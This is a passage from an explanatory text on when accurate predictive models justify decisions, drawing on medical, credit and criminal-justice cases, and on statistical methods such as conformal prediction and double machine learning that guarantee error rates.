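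They express the difference in a formula. If X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both, then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the value of the action when the outcome is held fixed. An umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance otherwise, so the commuter has to predict Y, whether it will rain, to know this value. The rest of the formula is the value the action has through changing the outcome, and calculating it requires the causal effect ∂Y/∂X₀, which is zero for an umbrella. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero because the dance has no value apart from any rain it might bring.

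Kleinberg and colleagues think that many public decisions resemble the umbrella. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 people a year receive through Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people. An operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so surgery is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Using insurance claims for 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, they trained a regression with 3,305 variables on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. In all, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did. (The paper's text gives 56%, but only the 43.5% in its table fits the other figures.)

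They then simulated moving operations from the riskiest tenth of recipients to eligible patients who had not had one, starting with those of median risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

### What the step from accuracy to action assumes

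The inference from "the model is accurate" to "act on its output" needs several premises that people usually leave unstated:

1. The model accurately predicts a recorded outcome for the people whom the decision concerns.
2. The recorded outcome is the one that matters.
3. Acting on the predictions does not change the conditions that the model relies on.
4. The people whom the model ranks highest gain most from the action.

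If all four claims hold, the decision-maker should act on the people the model ranks highest. A test set can support only the claim about accuracy.

Kleinberg and colleagues gave some support for the others. They ignored deaths in the first month, many of which the surgery itself might have caused, and chose a limit of twelve months because earlier studies had found substantial disability at six months but improvement at twelve. In a footnote, they ask whether the riskiest patients might also be the ones who benefit most from surgery. Visits to doctors for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests that the riskiest patients were in about as much pain as other patients. This evidence is indirect, since treatment before an operation doesn't measure relief after it.

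The evidence is weaker for the replacement patients, because the model learned from people who had surgery and the simulation applied it to people who had not. Doctors may have turned some of them down for reasons that insurance claims don't record, such as frailty, in which case those patients were more likely to die than the model predicted.

We can't assume in advance whether patients at higher risk will benefit more or less from a treatment. The hip replacement patients most likely to die soon have the least time to benefit from the surgery. But in the RECOVERY trial, dexamethasone helped ventilated patients, who were at the highest risk, much more than it helped the others. Doctors are right to give the drug to the sickest patients. They know this from the trial and could not have learned it from a forecast of who will die.

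### Low risk because of good care

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced rules that people could read, had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

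Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often than the average pneumonia patient because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A rule that predicts lower risk for asthma patients would therefore appear accurate on a test set from the same hospitals. But a hospital that used the rule to decide which patients to treat as outpatients would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

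In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 asthma patients in intensive care, where 5% die, but 20% would die if treated at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death is correct, but if the hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, deaths would rise from 50 to 200. In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(death | asthma), while the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

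The researchers chose logistic regression over the more accurate networks. They knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from a network, such as dropping the variable. But nobody could interpret the networks, so they might have contained similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up one curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect or delete each part. On records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that earlier or more intensive care explained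 these two patterns as well. Doctors can notice a suspicious pattern in a readable model, but they need to know how hospitals treat these patients to tell whether the pattern is dangerous.

The same model can suit one user and not another. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited pneumonia model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthma patients under the care they already get, so the model's low risk estimate is correct for that purpose.

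### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such score and the health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

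The score predicted medical costs in the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat Black patients. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately. When the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

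They then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Of the patients whom a cost model placed in the top 3%, 14.1% were Black. The share was 26.7% for a model that predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the next year. This model was worse at finding expensive patients: its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Choosing between the two by their accuracy on cost would therefore have favored the model that missed more of the patients' health needs.

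Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

Predicting illness instead of cost solves one problem, but health systems would still be assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that finding the patients who will benefit most is a causal question, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by making this assumption. A patient with five advanced illnesses might gain less from an extra nurse than a patient with two that are still manageable, and no measure of illness can determine which patient would gain more.

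### Forecasts that change the outcome

A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are supposed to predict. Ordinary expected error assumes a fixed population. In their theory the population depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the population that results when people act on its predictions, the performative risk is

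PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error of any model on the population that its own use produces, so retraining on that population leaves it unchanged.

Their simplest example, a biased coin, can stand for the loans. Applicants are either riskier (X = 1) or safer (X = −1). The model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the model's scores affect default. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the bank treats everyone alike, 70% of the riskier applicants and 30% of the safer ones default, and a model trained on those records predicts exactly those rates. Once the bank uses the model to set interest rates, 74% of the riskier applicants default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which pushes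 defaults to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, both the prediction and the default rate settle at 75%, where θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

At that point the forecasts are exactly right, and a bank that compares them with outcomes will find nothing wrong. But without the scores, five of every 75 defaults among riskier applicants would not have happened. (Among safer applicants, who get better terms, defaults fall from 30% to 25%.)

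Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk is even worse for the riskier group. That model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one-third. It predicts that 83% of riskier applicants will default, and about 77% do. It exaggerates the risk, but the exaggeration makes people's outcomes more certain and so easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts a jam there. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise it may never converge. For example, if an event happens exactly when the forecast is below one-half, a forecaster who retrains will alternate forever between predicting 1 and 0.

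The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this problem invalidated published economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), later scholars replied that an accurate forecast exists in principle as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If the event's probability is plotted against the forecast probability, a continuous curve that stays between 0 and 1 must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the two are equal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect the outcomes. It also shows that these predictions are often undesirable, as the bank's forecast of 75% is.

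### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, consider such failures typical. Predictive optimisation is their term for using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then making decisions about those individuals from the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, papers and web pages, found 47 potential examples and studied eight in detail. One of the eight is COMPAS, a tool that estimates for American courts whether defendants will reoffend or fail to appear if released before trial. They raise seven objections:

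| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, so extra support would do little |
| The recorded outcome is not the one that matters | Courts care about crimes, but the data record arrests, which also depend on where the police are |
| The model meets a different population | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
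| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two variables does about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS has a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants |
| People can't effectively contest decisions | Defendants can't correct errors in the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement |

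Better engineering can't always fix the unequal errors. Suppose that a score has two levels, and that in each of two groups 60% of people with the high score and 10% of those with the low score reoffend. The score then means the same thing in both groups. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second reoffend, then 80% of the first group and 20% of the second must have the high score. Among people who do not reoffend, 64% of the first group and 10% of the second have the high score. An imperfect score that means the same for everyone will produce unequal rates like these whenever groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

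Wang and colleagues also deny that many problems resemble the umbrella. They report finding no real case in which a decision-maker could choose the best action without causal modelling. On joint replacement, they object that Kleinberg and colleagues treat all patients at a given risk as if they would benefit equally, and that some patients would accept a high risk of dying for a chance of less pain. They add that their objection is weaker if the model identifies only the riskiest 1%. In criminal justice, they argue that prediction draws attention away from better remedies. One study found that reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who failed to appear.

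They conclude that people should presume predictive optimisation is illegitimate unless its developers can answer the objections. They suggest lotteries among qualified candidates as an alternative, or simple public categories like those that gave health workers and the elderly early access to covid-19 vaccines. The public could understand and debate those categories, which also rewarded health workers for the risks they had taken, whereas a forecast of who was most likely to die would not have rewarded them.

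They report concrete evidence for most of the objections to COMPAS, but for a life-insurance tool called Velogica all seven ratings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, partly because companies disclose so little. In most of the objections they also compare the tools with an ideal, but a court that stops using COMPAS has to rely on something else, usually a judge.

### Whether human judgement does better

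In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple formulas predict people's behaviour at least as well as experts do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) begins with the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

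Burgess then compared his method's predictions for 1,000 men with those of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted a violation. Burgess's formula was right 86% and 51% of the time, respectively, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists were sometimes uncertain. Later reviews found similar results. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, mechanical methods did clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in 6%.

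In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions and calculated that following an algorithm's ranking could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They suggest that judges treat noise as signal. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education would bring large benefits at no net cost to the government. They take this as a reason to develop and evaluate more algorithms, not necessarily to expand the ones they studied.

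Recht accepts the evidence but calls the contest "a rigged game". Meehl considered only questions with a few possible answers, gave the expert and the formula the same recorded data, and judged both by their average score. Take all the people who share the same recorded features x, and let q be the fraction of them for whom the event happens. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the penalties for predicting p when the event does and does not happen, the average penalty for this group is

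q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction depends only on the scoring rule and on q, the rate of the outcome among similar cases. With a squared penalty, the best prediction is q. If 30 of 100 similar prisoners reoffend, predicting 0.3 for each gives an average penalty of 0.21, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. The ideal forecaster is therefore a table that lists the rate for each group of similar cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines which method is best.

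Meehl recognized that a clinician may notice something a statistical table leaves out. A table might show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but a clinician can see that he has broken his leg. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they claim that a case is special, and ignoring such claims if the clinicians do worse than the table.

Recht's derivation shows less than his phrase suggests. It proves that the best possible forecast is a rate, but nobody knows the rate for future cases, and a formula based on few or outdated records could still lose to an experienced clinician. Only the studies show that formulas built from ordinary records usually come close enough to that rate to win. Recht is more persuasive about what the contest leaves out. On the pneumonia records, a forecaster would score well by giving asthma patients a low risk of death,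 yet the doctors who sent those patients to intensive care were right to treat them as being in great danger.

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes a similar point about medicine. Psychologists have compared clinicians with formulas only on risk assessment, so their results don't show that requiring doctors to follow guidelines would lead to better treatment than letting them decide.

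### Trials of tools in use

Researchers can test a tool's assumptions together by randomly assigning some doctors or wards to use it and comparing patient outcomes. Such trials are still uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and only three went beyond accuracy to look at what happened in real care.

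Some trials of hospital alerts show faster treatment. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a Thai hospital's sepsis alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In a randomised study of 598 patients, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under usual care. The reported effects on deaths came from non-randomised studies.

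Faster or different treatment doesn't always help. *The early warning paradox* (2025) describes two randomised trials of pop-up alerts about patients with acute kidney injury. In one, doctors used a recommended set of treatments more often, and in the other, they more often stopped drugs that can damage the kidneys. Neither trial showed better outcomes for patients. In the first, 15.6% of patients at non-teaching hospitals died with the alerts and 8.6% without them, though this is a result for one subgroup and may exaggerate the harm. Poor forecasting probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit, since the alerts were about an injury the patients already had.

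Larger claims often rest on weaker study designs. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes a study, reported in July 2026, of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that had introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that updates continuously from the health record. Deaths fell from 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the score to 18.6% afterward. The odds of death fell by about 24%, but by 18% once the researchers adjusted for the patients' risk, so part of the improvement came from differences between the patients. Other changes at the hospitals during the same period could account for some of the rest.

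*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports another non-randomised comparison, in which using a prediction tool was associated with fewer cardiac arrests and deaths on general wards. Patients did worse where staff responded late or ignored alerts. This is consistent with alerts helping only by prompting staff to respond, but wards that respond late may also be short of staff, which would harm patients with or without alerts.

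The strongest evidence for such tools comes from a trial of CONCERN, an early warning system. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Patients in the units with the system also went home sooner. The trial justifies using the system in units like these, but it doesn't show whether the patients with the highest scores benefited most. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the benefit at different levels of predicted risk.

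CONCERN also depends on what people do. It bases its hourly scores on when and how often nurses check each patient, because nurses watch a patient more closely when they notice small changes, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains. If nurses came to trust the score and checked low-scoring patients less often, they would remove the information the score relies on.

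## Error guarantees that do not assume a true model

Few tools get a randomised trial like CONCERN's, but developers can still obtain some guarantees about a tool's errors without one, even if nobody understands how its model works. Hoeffding's inequality already gave a guarantee for a model's average error. Statisticians have since found ways to guarantee the error rate of lists of possible answers, to limit one kind of mistake, and to estimate averages and treatment effects with the help of opaque models. In each case the researcher corrects the model using data it was not trained on, so the guarantee depends on where those data came from.

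### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose that a hospital has a neural network that gives each new patient a probability for each of 20 diagnoses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

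1. Collect n calibration cases that had no part in the training and whose true diagnoses doctors have established.
2. Score each case by how badly the network did, which is one minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate the hospital will accept.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

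With 99 calibration cases and an α of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the hospital lists every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 15%. The list might contain one diagnosis for an easy case and four for a hard one.

The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If the patients are exchangeable and no scores tie, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The list contains the true diagnosis exactly when that rank is at most 90, which has a 90% probability.

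The probability that the list contains the truth is called coverage. Without ties, it lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so for 99 cases it lies between 90% and 91%. Here it is exactly 90% because k needed no rounding. With 100 cases, k would be 91 and the coverage 91/101, or 90.1%.

This argument does not depend on how the network works. If the network gave every diagnosis an unrelated random number, the lists would still contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, but each would include about 18 of the 20 diagnoses. We can therefore judge how good a model is by the length of its lists.

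The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With 99 cases, long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about three points, so an unlucky hospital could have 84% coverage for as long as it kept its cut-off. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

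### Who gets the wrong lists

Coverage is an average over patients too. Suppose that the lists contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four-fifths of the total, and for 70% of everyone else. The overall coverage is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but three in ten of the remaining patients get a list without their illness on it. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions, unless its lists are too long to be useful. The hospital can extend the guarantee to particular groups by choosing them in advance and calculating a separate cut-off for each. Each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups the hospital didn't choose.

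You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicting deaths in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and 58,879 from different units of another hospital. They grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, choosing the one whose availability varied most between sites. In all six comparisons, a separate cut-off for each group brought the worst-off group closer to the 90% target than a single cut-off did, by a median of 1.9 points.

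When they examined the 82 hospitals one at a time, the improvement shrank for all three predictors, and for one predictor the separate cut-offs did slightly worse than the single one. Pooling the hospitals had let errors cancel. Coverage of 85% at one hospital and 95% at another averages to 90%, but patients at the first hospital still get only 85% coverage.

### When the patients change

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. If the harder-to-diagnose group in the example made up half of the patients at another hospital, the same network and cut-off would have 82.5% coverage there. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), researchers resampled medical images to change the mix of diagnoses, and coverage no longer met its target. They recommend weighting the calibration cases to match the new mix if the hospital knows it, or collecting new calibration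 cases.

Weighting can also restore the guarantee when the patients' features change. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a scan-reading system calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, when only 5% of its future patients will be infants. The developers can correct for this by giving the adults' scores more weight. They must know how much more or less common each kind of patient has become, and patients with given features must still have the same chance of each disease as before.

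*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how far coverage can fall. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease (CKD) from the records of 400 patients at an Indian hospital. With a target of 90%, coverage was 80–98% on other patients from the same data, but only 21–25% on 97 patients from Boston. The Boston test was a deliberate stress test. In the Indian data 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston, and seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them with typical Indian values.

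The lists gave little warning. One of the models, a logistic regression, listed a single answer for every Boston patient, so a doctor who took a short list as a sign of confidence would have trusted it completely. It was right for only 23.7% of those patients. Exactly that share had the disease, so the model had probably called every patient ill.

Software that detects distribution shift may not give a hospital useful warning that a model's coverage is falling. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that standard indicators detected a shift in all eight tasks used to compare them, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. A model's reliance on its single most important feature was a better warning sign, with a correlation of 0.85 with the severity of the failure across 16 tasks. Sixteen tasks are too few to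 establish a general rule, but a hospital could check for this reliance before using the model on patients.

### Capping one kind of mistake

An ordinary conformal cut-off counts all wrong lists equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than alarming a healthy patient. Neyman-Pearson classification applies the logic of significance tests to single cases. The null hypothesis is that the patient has the condition that would be worse to miss, here cancer. A type I error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy, and the method keeps the rate of this error among cancer patients below a chosen α.

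Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, do this for any model that gives patients a score, where a higher score means more likely to be healthy. They leave n cancer patients out of the training data, score them with the trained model, and use the k-th smallest score as a threshold. The classifier declares a new patient healthy only if the patient's score is above the threshold.

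The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all cancer patients would score above it. Take the level that 95% of all cancer patients score below, for an α of 5%. The k-th smallest score can lie below this level only if at least k of the n patients scored below it, and each of them does so with a probability of 95%. This gives a limit on the probability that the true type I error rate exceeds α:

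P(type I error rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j patients out of n. The researcher picks the smallest k that brings the sum below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. With 59 left-out cancer patients, only the highest score qualifies, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049, just under 5%. With fewer than 59, no threshold taken from their scores can give the guarantee. With 500, the researcher can allow 16 to score above the threshold, or 3.2% instead of 5%.

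The difference between 3.2% and 5% is an allowance for chance. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and set the threshold without this allowance, so that no more than 5% of the cancer cases in each dataset scored above it. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true type I error rate below 5%. Setting the threshold on the training cases would add another source of error, because a model usually does better on cases it learned from than on new ones.

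The Neyman-Pearson lemma would also give the rule with the fewest false alarms if we knew the probability of each set of features among cancer patients and among healthy people, but nobody can estimate these probabilities well when there are thousands of features. Tong and colleagues therefore guarantee only the type I error rate and let the type II error rate depend on the quality of the model.

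Capping one kind of error can leave the other too high to accept. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, used records of 6,172 people in Florida from the court data behind the COMPAS debate. Their model predicted reoffending within two years from age, earlier offences and the COMPAS score. When they allowed the model to wrongly label at most 25% of non-reoffenders as reoffenders, it missed well over 25% of the reoffenders. They then capped both errors and allowed the classifier to leave some people unlabelled. The guarantee covers only the people who receive a label, and both caps hold together with a probability of at least 95%.

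| Cap on both error rates | People left undecided, on average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95.8% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 30% | 35.5% |

A court that wanted both error rates below 25% would therefore have to decide nearly two-thirds of the cases some other way, and the guarantee does not cover a judge's errors on those cases. The size of the calibration sample explains some of the undecided cases, but many probably remain undecided because these three features predict reoffending poorly.

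The caps remain valid in a place where reoffending is rarer, as long as reoffenders and non-reoffenders each have the same kinds of records as before. But if the police there make more arrests for minor offences, people who will not reoffend will have longer records, and the classifier will mislabel more of them. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, explain that when the protected class's records change, a classifier that meets its cap in the old population may exceed it in the new one. Their method combines plentiful old data with some cases from the new place. If the old data prove irrelevant, it does about as well as using the new cases alone, but some new cases are always necessary.

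### Averages that use a model's predictions

Scientists often want to know something about a whole population, but labels from human experts are expensive. Suppose a health service has 50,500 chest scans and wants to know what share show pneumonia. Radiologists have read 500, chosen at random, and software has read all 50,500.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two sources. The estimate is the average prediction on the N unlabelled cases minus the average error on the n labelled ones:

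estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) × Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the software's reading, X̃ᵢ an unlabelled scan, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ a labelled scan and the radiologist's verdict. If the software reports pneumonia too often, the labelled scans reveal by how much, and the second term removes the excess. The two averages come from separate scans, so their variances add:

variance = σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N

Suppose that half of the scans show pneumonia, so the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5. The software's readings have about the same spread, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is roughly what results if it is wrong about 4% of the scans. The standard errors are:

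radiologists' readings alone: 0.5/√500 ≈ 0.022

both sources: √(0.2²/500 + 0.5²/50,000) ≈ 0.009

Without the software, the radiologists would have to read about 2,900 scans to match the second figure. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labelled scans, so adding more unlabelled ones would hardly help.

If the health service skipped the correction and all of the software's mistakes were false alarms, it would wrongly estimate that 54% of the scans show pneumonia, with a 95% margin of only 0.4 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same problem with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had used its predictions to study whether chemical modifications are more common in the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that was far too narrow and considerably overstated the association.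 With the correction, the researchers needed 316 labelled data points to detect the association, compared with 799 without AlphaFold. Across six such applications, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%.

Poor predictions can increase the standard error. If the software were wrong about 36% of the scans, the standard error would be 0.027, higher than the radiologists achieve alone. *PPI++* (2023) adds a parameter that researchers tune to the data to give the predictions less weight when they are inaccurate.

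The guarantee assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. If all 500 labelled scans came from a hospital where the software makes no mistakes, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 54%. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the populations differ, but researchers must know something about how they differ. The method also corrects the software only to match the labels, which may themselves be a poor measure of what researchers want to study, as medical costs were a poor measure of illness.

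### Treatment effects from flexible predictors

Estimating a treatment's effect from ordinary records is a similar problem, because the outcome each patient would have had under the other treatment is missing. In the invented hospitals, researchers know the outcomes with dexamethasone for the 4,680 patients who took it but have to predict them for the other 5,320. The pneumonia estimator would work here unchanged if the treated patients were a random sample, but doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients.

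Double machine learning therefore uses two kinds of predictor. One predicts the outcome, written m̂(x), and the other predicts the probability that a patient with features x gets the drug, written ê(x). The estimated death rate if everyone took the drug is the average over all patients of

m̂(x) + (D/ê(x)) × (Y − m̂(x))

D is 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the rest, and Y is 1 for patients who died. The second part again corrects for the predictor's errors, but it weights each treated patient by 1/ê(x) so that types of patients who rarely get the drug are not underrepresented. Researchers calculate the death rate without the drug in the same way and subtract it from the rate with the drug.

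Both predictors will be somewhat wrong, but most of their error disappears. Take patients with the same features, for whom the true death rate on the drug is m and the true probability of getting it is e. Since a share e of them take the drug, the formula averages m̂ + (e/ê)(m − m̂), and its error is

(m̂ − m) × (1 − e/ê)

This is a product of two errors, so it is small if both are small and zero if either is zero. In the invented hospitals, 29.3% of ventilated patients die on the drug and 90% of them receive it. If the predictors estimate these figures as 35% and 80%, the formula gives 28.6%, which is off by 0.7 points, whereas the outcome predictor alone is off by 5.7.

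Statisticians call this insensitivity Neyman orthogonality, after the same Jerzy Neyman. It matters because the error of a machine-learning model shrinks more slowly with added cases than the error of a simple average. If each predictor's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of cases, the product of two such errors shrinks with the square root, as the average's error does. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to average treatment effects, using predictors such as random forests and neural networks.

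The other ingredient is cross-fitting. Researchers split the records into, say, five parts and calculate the formula for each part with predictors trained on the other four. Otherwise the predictors would already have learned the outcomes that the correction relies on, and their errors would look too small. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with 10,000 repetitions that tested how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect:

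| Predictors used | With cross-fitting | Without cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and treatment, combined as above | 94.5% | 91.1% |
| Outcome only | 83.4% | 81.5% |
| Treatment only | 85.1% | 85.3% |

In this simulation, combining the predictors mattered more than cross-fitting, and only the two together came close to the promised 95%.

The guarantee depends on causal assumptions, whichever predictor researchers choose. One is overlap, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of getting either treatment. In the invented hospitals, only 160 of the 1,600 ventilated patients went without the drug, so each must represent ten patients. If only 16 had gone without it, each would have to represent a hundred, and a few unusual deaths could change the result. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) deals with limited overlap in studies of how much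 of the gap between two groups their characteristics account for.

The recorded features must also include every confounder and exclude consequences of the treatment, such as birthweight in the study of smoking. If the invented hospitals had not recorded breathing support, double machine learning would get the sign of dexamethasone's effect wrong, as the T-learner did. Its 95% interval would be an increase in the death rate of about 1.5 to 4.8 points, which would rule out a benefit.

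Researchers can drop the assumption about confounders if they assign the treatment at random. In the RECOVERY trial, a computer gave each patient in the comparison about a one in three chance of dexamethasone, so ê equals e for everyone. The product of errors is then zero, so even a poor outcome predictor does not bias the result. A more accurate predictor can still narrow the interval.

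## Accountability to regulators, courts and the person affected

A guarantee that a procedure errs in at most 5% of cases is a promise about many people taken together. Someone who goes to prison partly because of a risk score usually also wants to know why, and how to get a mistake put right. Accountability means being obliged to justify a decision to the people it affects, and being open to correction by them or by a court or regulator. People who ask for it may want any of four things:

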